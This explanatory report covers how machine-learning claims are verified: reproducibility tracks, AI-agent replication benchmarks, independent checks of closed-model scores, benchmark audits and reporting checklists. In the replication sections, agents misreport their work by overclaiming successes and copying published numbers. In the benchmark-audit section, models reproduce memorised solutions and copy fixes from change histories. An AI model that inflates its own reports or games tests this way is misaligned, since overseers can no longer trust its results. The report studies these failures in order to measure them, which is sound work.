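NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a team to first have its study accepted by Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that runs the peer review. The team can register its interest while TMLR is reviewing the study, or nominate it after acceptance. A TMLR area chair can also nominate it. The 2026 track covers studies accepted between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. The organisers then check that the study fits the track and decide whether it qualifies for a talk or a poster. The team presents its work at NeurIPS in Sydney in December, but TMLR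 remains the publisher and the study doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

The studies must concern work published since 2025 in a leading machine learning conference or journal. The organisers welcome successful, partial and failed replications. They also accept studies of several related papers and of tools that automate replication. They strongly recommend sharing the replication code but don't require it.

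The track gives researchers credit for checking other people's work, including when the original result holds up. But the teams choose which papers to test, so the share of published replications that succeed can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole field. Volunteers will also test only a tiny fraction of the papers published at leading conferences.

### Badges and checks after publication

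Someone who reads the original paper may never find out that another team has replicated it. Some publishers therefore put badges on papers. Since 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, has offered five. Three mean that the authors' files are available, that they work, or that they are easy to reuse. The other two mean that someone else obtained the results, either with the authors' files ("Results Reproduced") or without them ("Results Replicated"). In 2025 the journal *IEEE Access* introduced two badges, one for code that is available and one for code that runs and produces the outputs the authors describe.

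López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) point out in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that ACM's checks mostly take place before publication and usually depend on authors volunteering. They want journals and conference proceedings to accept verification reports from any research group on published papers. A report would list the claims tested, compare the new results with the originals, and give the hardware, software, random seeds, range of settings tried and acceptable tolerance. Peer reviewers would check the report, and each paper could earn up to two badges linked to the verified code.

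To earn the replication badge, the second team would have to write its code without using the authors' code. Having an AI agent rewrite the original in another programming language wouldn't count. Teams would have to declare any access to the authors' files, because reviewers can't easily tell whether someone has looked at public code.

Journals are a safer place for these records than an outside website. Papers with Code, which linked papers to code and benchmark results, disappeared in mid-2025, and many links contributed by other researchers were lost. But under the proposed badge system, partial confirmations wouldn't earn a badge, so a paper without one might have been partly confirmed or never tested.

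### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could test far more papers than volunteers can. Earlier benchmarks often used papers whose code was already known to work, and according to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models score close to the maximum on one of these, CORE-Bench. RECLAIM, a newer benchmark, is harder because agents receive only each paper and the files its authors released.

For each paper, the researchers fixed a target in advance, usually the result of the experiment that needed the least computing to support the central claim. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of images. The agent received the target and a computing budget but had to work out the experimental settings from the paper. The 100 papers fall into three tiers.

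| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers | Most papers any one agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model weights | Run the code or test the model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data is public | Write the method from the description | 33 | 5 (15%) |

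DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, succeeding on 27 of 100 papers. The other agents were Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Together, the four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, at an average cost of about $12 per attempt. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents could do. Each agent tried each paper only once, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

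An agent that knows the target can just report it, so another language model audited every attempt. The auditor traced each reported number to the program run that produced it and checked whether the agent used the right experiment and data. If necessary, it recalculated the score from the saved outputs. A number copied from the paper scored zero. Three people also graded the attempts, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82.

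The agents' own reports were much less reliable. The agents reported 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, and the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, listing 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

The table shows how the 400 attempts ended. It lists 72 successes because the model that labelled the outcomes put one of the 73 confirmed reproductions in another category.

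| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the target | 72 |
| Ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Tested the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Couldn't build or install the software | 24 |
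| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Most of these failures are better evidence about the agent than about the paper. The 76 faithful attempts that missed the target are the most relevant to whether the papers' claims are true. But nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines, so even these misses could be due to an agent's mistake, a different random seed or different hardware. Some papers did contribute to the failures, including seven for which a released file gave a different setting from the paper.

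A larger computing budget would probably not have helped much. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget, so most agents gave up early or wrongly believed they had finished. Successful agents more often ran the authors' main program. When they had to rebuild part of a method, they checked it against a number in the paper before starting a compute-heavy run.

### Why match rates were higher in physics and social science

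Agents seem to do much better in two other fields. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 work through 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for calculating the properties of materials. The agent's results were within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims, and within 10% for 83.2%. Using the looser tolerance therefore adds about 42 claims to the number counted as replicated.

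Kohler and colleagues tested combinations of four models and four harnesses on 48 papers in economics and political science. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code or results. Depending on the model and harness, 75% to 91% of their coefficients had the right sign. The best combination came within 1.96 standard errors of the published value more than 80% of the time.

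These percentages aren't comparable with RECLAIM's, because the tasks and the scoring were different.

| | RECLAIM | Physics | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | From NeurIPS 2025, with no requirement that anyone had reproduced them | All relied on one established program | People had already reproduced them |
| What the agent had | The paper and whatever its authors released | The paper, the program and short guides to using it | A description of the methods, and the data |
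| Who chose the claims | The researchers, in advance | The agent, based on what it could do in the time | The researchers, who included all usable tables |
| What counted | One result per paper, pass or fail | Each number separately | Each coefficient separately |

The physics agent had a large advantage because it chose the claims and could leave out calculations that would take too long. Scoring each number separately also produces higher rates than scoring whole papers. Huang graded only six of the 111 papers as exact reproductions, although about 91% were at least qualitatively correct. RECLAIM's rates also rise when partial results count. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully reproduced only nine of 33 papers but got at least a partial result for 22.

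In social science, the paper's results were known to be reproducible, and guessing that every coefficient was positive would have given the right sign 68% of the time. The figures for signs also leave out coefficients that the agent failed to produce. The best combination produced 86% of the required coefficients, so counting the missing ones as errors would lower its score from 91% to about 78%.

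### What a failed replication means

When a replication fails, the original claim may be wrong, the paper may omit a necessary detail, or the second team may have made a mistake. How strongly a failure counts against the paper depends on how often that team succeeds when the claim is correct. Suppose a share w of claims is wrong, wrong claims never replicate, and the team replicates a share r of the correct ones. After a failure, the chance that the claim is wrong is

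w ÷ (w + (1 − w)(1 − r)).

If 10% of claims are wrong and an agent replicates 30% of the correct ones, a failed replication raises the chance that a claim is wrong from 10% to about 14%. A failure by a team that replicates 85% of correct claims raises it to about 43%. A failed replication by an agent with a success rate like those in RECLAIM is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

Missing details seem to be a common cause of failed replications. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false, and remembers being stopped mainly by unclear notation, missing steps, equations he couldn't work out and unreported settings. In one of the social science papers, the data recorded Democrats as party 200, but the paper didn't mention this. One agent guessed 100 and got the analysis wrong, while another guessed 200 and did better. When a replicator guesses correctly, through skill or luck, the gap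 in the paper can go unnoticed.

A language model attributed the largest share of the discrepancies in that study to gaps or mistakes in the papers' descriptions, and the next largest to errors by the agents. These shares are approximate, because people confirmed only 33 of the 49 explanations they checked and were unsure about ten.

The harness can also weaken a replicator. GPT-5.4 got 91% of the signs right in one harness and 75% in another. In physics, some early agents wrongly decided that the program couldn't do a calculation and skipped it. In a test on 15 papers, this problem disappeared after Huang added two short reference files and a rule that agents consult them before giving up.

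An agent's results can also vary between runs on the same paper. Kohler and colleagues ran two of their systems three times on each of 20 papers. The grades for whole tables were fairly stable, but between 25% and 32% of the comparisons between runs differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A single failed run could easily result from this variation, so it makes sense to repeat the attempt before blaming the paper.

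Successful replications also need checking. Kohler and colleagues found that agents in early versions of their system often copied the published results if they could see them, so the team removed the numbers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi (2026) gave agents the original data and code for 221 tasks, some of which were impossible because data was missing. Giving the agents the paper as well modestly improved their performance but biased them on the impossible tasks. Subtle changes to the prompt could also push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the expected result.

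A failed replication is more convincing when the same method works on a similar case. Huang's agent calculated an energy difference in tungsten disulfide as 429 units, while the paper it was replicating reported 571. For a related material, the agent's result was within 2% of the paper's, which suggests that its method was sound. Experiments give 400 to 410 for tungsten disulfide, so the paper was probably wrong. Few AI papers can be checked against a physical measurement, so someone else has to check the agent's work. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of a 2026 challenge to reproduce ICML papers with agents rechecked every claim that a paper was false.

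## Outside checks on claims about closed models

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to rebuild a method from an academic paper, even without the authors' code, but nobody outside a leading AI company can rebuild its best model. The company keeps the weights, the training data and often its test harness private, and training a comparable model would cost more than almost anyone else can pay. Outsiders have to test the model through whatever access the company gives them, which may not include the version that produced the published score.

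Some claims are about a company's internal use of a model rather than its test results. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Even with unlimited use of both models, an outsider couldn't learn how much time the researchers saved.

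Scores in a launch announcement can change before outsiders have time to check them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra. One score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m. on launch day, 78% by 5:17 p.m., and 83% when the article appeared. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies scores before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That could explain why Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the post, but it doesn't explain changes made after the post was public.

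### What each kind of access can test

Outsiders' access ranges from an ordinary customer account to working on site at the company. The table shows which claims they can test with each kind of access.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Claims it can test | What the outsider still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model, on the same terms as other customers | The product reaches a stated score under stated settings | Earlier versions and the developer's private harness |
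| Early access | A version of the model before release | The model has, or seems to lack, a capability, while the developer can still delay the release | Whether customers will get the same version |
| Access without safeguards | A copy with its filters off and little or no training to refuse | The model can't do something dangerous even when it tries | How the developer ran and selected its own tests |
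| Internal records | Logs, unpublished results and internal reports | The published score wasn't the best of many, or the model saved researchers several weeks | Anything the developer didn't record or chose not to hand over |
| Staff placed inside the company | Continuing contact with the people, records and systems | The company follows its own safety procedures, and its records are complete | Whatever the company keeps from them |

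These kinds of access can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. A reviewer who reads every internal report but can't run the model has to trust the developer's measurements. A tester who can run the model without its safeguards can measure it independently but won't know what the developer left out of its report.

The right access also depends on the kind of test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three common ways to assess dangerous capabilities. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer already considers safe. An outsider can often do this through the public interface if refusals don't lower the scores. Another checks for one skill that experts regard as an obstacle to causing harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.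 For this test, the outsider usually needs a copy of the model that won't refuse.

The most direct assessment simulates a large part of the threat. For example, novices attempt a harmless version of the steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model and some without it. This requires human participants and takes longer than an automated benchmark. An evaluator with only a few days of early access can run the benchmark but not the simulation, so a short testing window limits how strong the evidence can be.

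### How ARC Prize verifies scores

The owner of a benchmark is well placed to check claims about scores on it, because the owner can keep some of the tasks secret and test every model in the same way. ARC Prize started verifying scores because developers often choose different tasks, prompts and other details when they report their own, so readers can't compare them fairly.

ARC Prize divides its tasks into a public set, which anyone can practise on, and two private sets. It shows the fully private set only to a few trusted parties and uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. Testing a closed model requires sending the semi-private tasks to the company's servers, so ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to keep the data. It also replaces the benchmark with a new version about once a year in case tasks leak anyway.

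ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so models should do better on them, and a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. On ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private tasks are easier, so a leak would widen the gap. For open-source entries, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the two results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

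ARC Prize runs the tests with its own public code and a configuration file for each model. It allows no tools, such as web search or code execution, unless the file specifies them. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays of each attempt and states which harness it used, so readers can tell that Astra's two scores came from different setups. Outsiders can inspect most of the procedure, but not the secret tasks.

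The verified score still has limits. ARC Prize reports a single run, so luck can affect the result. It also caps spending at $10,000 per run. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. Under the current cap, the cheaper setup could attempt only 50 tasks, and the more expensive one couldn't finish even one.

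The o3 preview also shows the weakness of testing before release. The ARC Prize Foundation measured the preview's scores itself, but those scores did not apply to the version released to customers, which later scored 53% on the same set at its medium reasoning level. The released version had less computing power, but the model had also changed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the Foundation thought that changes in architecture and training data might explain the drop, and it advised caution about scores from unpublished models.

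### The two o3 scores on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. Most rival models solved around 2% at the time. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports both figures and notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version.

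Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three other possible reasons for differences between its results and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or given the model more computing power, and the two organisations used different sets of problems. An earlier set contained 180 problems, while Epoch AI's private set contained 290.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set of 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would still score 15.5%. In that case, the rest of the gap must come from the model, the harness, the computing power or chance. Epoch AI couldn't work out how much each contributed because it didn't know how OpenAI had run its test. It had the same difficulty with the smaller o3-mini. *Don’t over-update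 on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

Both scores could be accurate for the configurations tested. But people who read in December that o3 had solved a quarter of the problems could easily have expected the same from the product.

OpenAI also had an advantage that other developers lacked. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. The two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke it. But outsiders can't verify that from a score alone, so the holdout set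 matters. A much lower score on problems whose solutions the developer has never seen is a warning sign.

### Audits of the tests themselves

An independent evaluator can follow the procedure perfectly and still get the wrong answer if the benchmark is faulty. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three of the most widely cited benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model has to fix a bug in the code, and its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem,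 and another team checked every flaw they reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

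The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI had picked because a strong model failed them. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If those 82 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models appeared to be close to the limit.

However, some models passed faulty tests for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. Memory doesn't necessarily explain that gain, since earlier models may also have solved some of these problems, but it makes the gain hard to interpret.

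To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used a separate model to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro.

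It withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers separately reviewed every suspicious task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken and the engineers judged 249 to be, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of those may be broken too.

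Faults in SWE-bench Pro could raise or lower a score, because some tests accept incomplete solutions and others reject correct ones. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about 25% with faults that mostly make a task harder to pass. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 75%, yet models reached 80.3%. A faulty task isn't always impossible, since a model may guess what a hidden test checks for. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

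FrontierMath had errors as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of changes but doesn't describe how Epoch AI found the errors. A marketing blog, Digital Applied (2026), reports that the correction did not change which models were ahead. Even so, scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because many questions or answers differ.

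| Benchmark | Auditor | How many problems had faults | What happened to earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 82 of the 138 it examined, from a total of 500 | Recent gains may partly reflect memorised solutions; OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 200 or 249 of 731, depending on the reviewers | Scores may be too low or too high; OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
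| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 147 of 350 | Old scores apply only to the old version |

A small correction to a benchmark can also favour some models. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the statement of one problem in the hardest section of FrontierMath. Epoch AI discloses that it then reran the problem only for models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain the point. This saved money and was unlikely to change the order at the top, but it shows why benchmark owners should publish both their corrections and how they apply them.

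OpenAI competes on both coding benchmarks it audited, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its published examples let others check some of its reasoning, and it embarrassed itself by retracting its own advice. The bigger problem is that companies had already used the scores to announce new models before these audits. OpenAI also tracked SWE-bench Verified under the framework it uses to decide whether its models are safe to release.

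### An outside test of AI research ability

Benchmarks can't easily test whether AI agents can do original research, because original research has no answer key. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences instead. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in.

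The researchers therefore tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public, and gave an AI agent each team's research question without the paper. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

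The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing, and full internet access. It could also ask other AI systems for reviews. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a clearer rewrite.

The agent did all the engineering without help. It searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this had expected the agent to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful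 signal existed.

Some of the reasons are in the logs. In one run the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agent responded mainly by adding caveats. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

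Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Even with a true success rate of 78%, an agent would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The low scores and detailed logs are more persuasive than the number of failures. The agent also left much of its budget unused, so a better harness might have helped. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

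The graders weren't neutral either, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. The researchers released the reviews, along with the agent's paper and logs for the paper that has since become public, so that other experts can judge for themselves. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

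The researchers needed no special access to either model for this test. They did need two unpublished research questions and experts willing to spend days grading the answers, which are harder to find. Independent evaluators can use the same method to test many claims about what a released model can do.

### Safety claims and the terms of access

Checking safety claims usually requires more cooperation from the developer. A released model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may be unable to do so or may have been trained not to. An outsider can't easily tell which through the public interface, and trying to get past the safeguards may break the company's terms of use. The developer may also hold much of the evidence, such as the OpenAI scores that METR used in its judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader needs to know which results the outside reviewer measured, which it checked against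 raw records and which it accepted from the developer.

Who paid the reviewer and what the reviewer was free to publish matter just as much. These terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator, as the cases below show.

| Work | Who paid | The developer's role | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's creation of FrontierMath | OpenAI | Owned the 300 problems it commissioned and saw most solutions | Scores for any model, but not the problems; it needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder |
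| Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 | xAI, which also provided computing credits | Recommended a limit on the length of responses | All results, with no non-disclosure agreement |
| Epoch AI's test of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google commissioned it | Commissioned the work, while Epoch AI kept editorial control | Its own findings |
| ARC Prize's verified scores | Donors, including AI companies | No say over methods or timing, and no access to the secret tasks as a sponsor | Results for an unreleased model within 30 days of its release |

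The first case shows how a confidentiality term can mislead people. Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its funding before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Until then, readers and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding. Epoch AI accepts that it should have told the mathematicians, since its contract allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor.

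Developers have legitimate reasons to ask for confidentiality. An evaluator with early access learns about an unreleased product, and one who tests a model without safeguards may discover how to do something dangerous. Evaluators need secrecy too. ARC Prize, for example, signs confidentiality agreements partly to stop its tasks from leaking. These secrets can be kept while still disclosing who paid, how long the test lasted and whether the developer could block publication. The 30-day rule is useful because a time limit protects an unreleased product without letting the developer hide a bad result permanently.

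Testing windows are short because a developer may keep changing the model until shortly before release, and each week of delay gives competitors an advantage. Testing an early version gives evaluators more time, but their results may not apply to the final version, as happened with the o3 preview. Evaluators can start the slow tests on an early version, repeat the quick ones on the final version, and report any difference.

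Developers also prefer to choose their own evaluators, because they want people with the right expertise who can keep a secret. There may be few such people for a subject like biological weapons. An evaluator who hopes for more work may avoid upsetting the client, but paid evaluators don't always publish flattering results. When xAI paid for the test of Grok 4, Epoch AI published a score of 2% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. That score may be too low, because connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and Epoch AI generally had to count those as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been about 19%.

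Epoch AI sells such tests to developers. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, it discloses Google's role in a note that also invites other companies to get in touch. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay and on possible alternatives. One option is for companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators.

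An independent evaluator can test most claims about a released product, but checking a safety claim usually means accepting some of the developer's conditions. Those conditions are worth accepting if the evaluator sees evidence that would otherwise stay hidden and can tell readers what the conditions were. The summaries that California requires must mention outside evaluators' role, but a bare statement that an outside group "reviewed" the model wouldn't tell readers how long the group spent or whether it had an unrestricted copy of the model or only the developer's slides.

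## Do checklists change outcomes?

Outside testers can examine only a few of the claims that developers and researchers publish. For the rest, readers depend on what the authors decided to report, and a checklist is a simple way to influence that decision. Some AI conferences have used checklists for more than five years, long enough for researchers to look for effects.

### What could improve

A checklist could make a difference at five points:

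1. The author ticks the box.
2. The paper contains the information.
3. Another team can reproduce the result.
4. The claim is correct.
5. Someone makes a better decision because of the paper, such as whether to build on a method or release a model.

A paper can pass one check and still fail the next. An author may tick the box for shared code even though the link is dead. If the link works, another team may run the code and get the published accuracy, but that figure could still be misleading if the test questions were in the training data. Even a correct result won't help a hospital that buys the system for patients unlike those in the study.

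Pineau and colleagues cite evidence that a surgical checklist reduced deaths and complications. But most research on reporting checklists only covers which boxes authors tick or what papers contain.

Randomly assigning papers to use a checklist or not can isolate the checklist's effect, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

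### What happened at NeurIPS in 2019

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code in the final version rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Pineau and colleagues call this encouraging but say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

The checklist probably didn't cause most of the rise. NeurIPS introduced its code policy the same year, and authors had already tried a draft of the checklist on the final versions of the 2018 papers. ICML had no checklist in 2019, only a policy that strongly encouraged authors to submit code, and 67% of its accepted papers had code in the final version.

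Authors' checklist answers were not always accurate. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their initial submission. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions, or about 29% of all submissions, though some reviewers may have missed a link to the code. The answers about error bars, which 36% of authors marked as not applicable, are also doubtful, as discussed earlier.

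Only 34% of reviewers said that the checklist answers helped them evaluate the paper. Reviewers said that code was available in 5,298 reviews, but they looked at it in only 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315. Reviewers who found the checklist useful also gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors, but reviewers who like a paper may also judge its checklist more generously.

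In the programme's reproducibility challenge, volunteers signed up to test 173 accepted papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. The organisers didn't publish a success rate because they thought most of the findings were too nuanced for a single score.

### What 10,405 completed forms reveal

*Reproducibility in NLP*, by Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge, analysed a much larger set of 10,405 completed checklist forms from four language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Smith and Dodge had helped design the checklist.

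One study compared the checklist forms of accepted papers with an earlier check of 50 papers from 2018. Eight of the ten comparable items were more common after the checklist was introduced. However, the 2018 figures came from researchers reading the papers, while the later ones came from authors' own answers. If authors overstated their code sharing as much as they apparently did at NeurIPS, the true share of papers with shared code would be about 33% instead of 46%. The 2018 figures are also imprecise, because an item found in half of 50 papers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The comparison therefore suggests that reporting improved but doesn't show by how much. Reporting then barely changed from one conference to the next.

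Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. The researchers grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, and that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). The relationship is much weaker for individual papers, because grouping averages out most of their other differences. The correlation also doesn't show that completing more items gets a paper accepted, since careful authors probably report more and also do better research.

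Papers whose authors answered "yes" to everything had acceptance rates below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get past a compulsory form. These papers should have done best if reviewers had trusted the forms, so the reviewers were apparently judging the papers themselves.

Only 46% of authors claimed to release their code. Reviewers at two of the conferences rated their papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, than papers without code. But the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate, so authors had little immediate incentive to share. Nearly one in 11 papers with new data neither shared the data nor described how the authors had collected it. Reviewers still accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of all papers.

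### Trends across five conferences

Coakley and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read 56,800 papers published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI between 2014 and 2024. They excluded theoretical papers, which left 52,328. For each paper, the model recorded which of seven kinds of information the paper contained and quoted the relevant text.

Over the decade, the share of papers that mentioned available code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with at least five of the seven kinds of information rose from 8% to 43%. To see whether checklists had sped up these improvements, the researchers fitted one trend line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist and another to the years after. The slope of each line is the average change in percentage points per year.

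| Information in the paper | NeurIPS slope, 2014–2018 | NeurIPS slope, 2019–2024 | Conferences where the slope rose, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 | 2 |
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 | 1 |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 | 2 |
| How the data was split | 0.28 | 2.10 | 1 |
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 | 5 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | 1.64 | 3 |
| Experimental setup | −0.80 | 3.06 | 1 |

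At NeurIPS, code sharing grew at almost the same rate before and after the checklist. The growth rate also stayed about the same at AAAI, rose slightly at IJCAI, and fell from 5.67 to 1.42 points a year at ICML. At ICLR, which introduced only an optional statement, the growth rate fell from 4.92 points a year to zero.

Coakley and colleagues compared how fast documentation improved before and after checklists were introduced, for seven kinds of information at five conferences. The rate rose in 15 of the 35 comparisons, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. They conclude that there is no statistical evidence that checklists made documentation improve faster (one-sided p = 0.84). The improvement had begun years before the checklists, and they suggest that the same movement towards open science may have led to both.

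This test could easily miss a real effect. To reach significance, it needed increases in at least 23 of the 35 comparisons. If checklists raised the chance of a steeper slope from 50% to 60%, the test would detect this only about 30% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because authors submit to several of these conferences and can carry habits from one to another. The test also weights tiny and huge increases equally, and could miss a single jump in the year a checklist arrived. Some slopes had to flatten because there was little left to improve. For example, 91% of papers already used open datasets by 2024. At ICML, the second trend line covers only two years.

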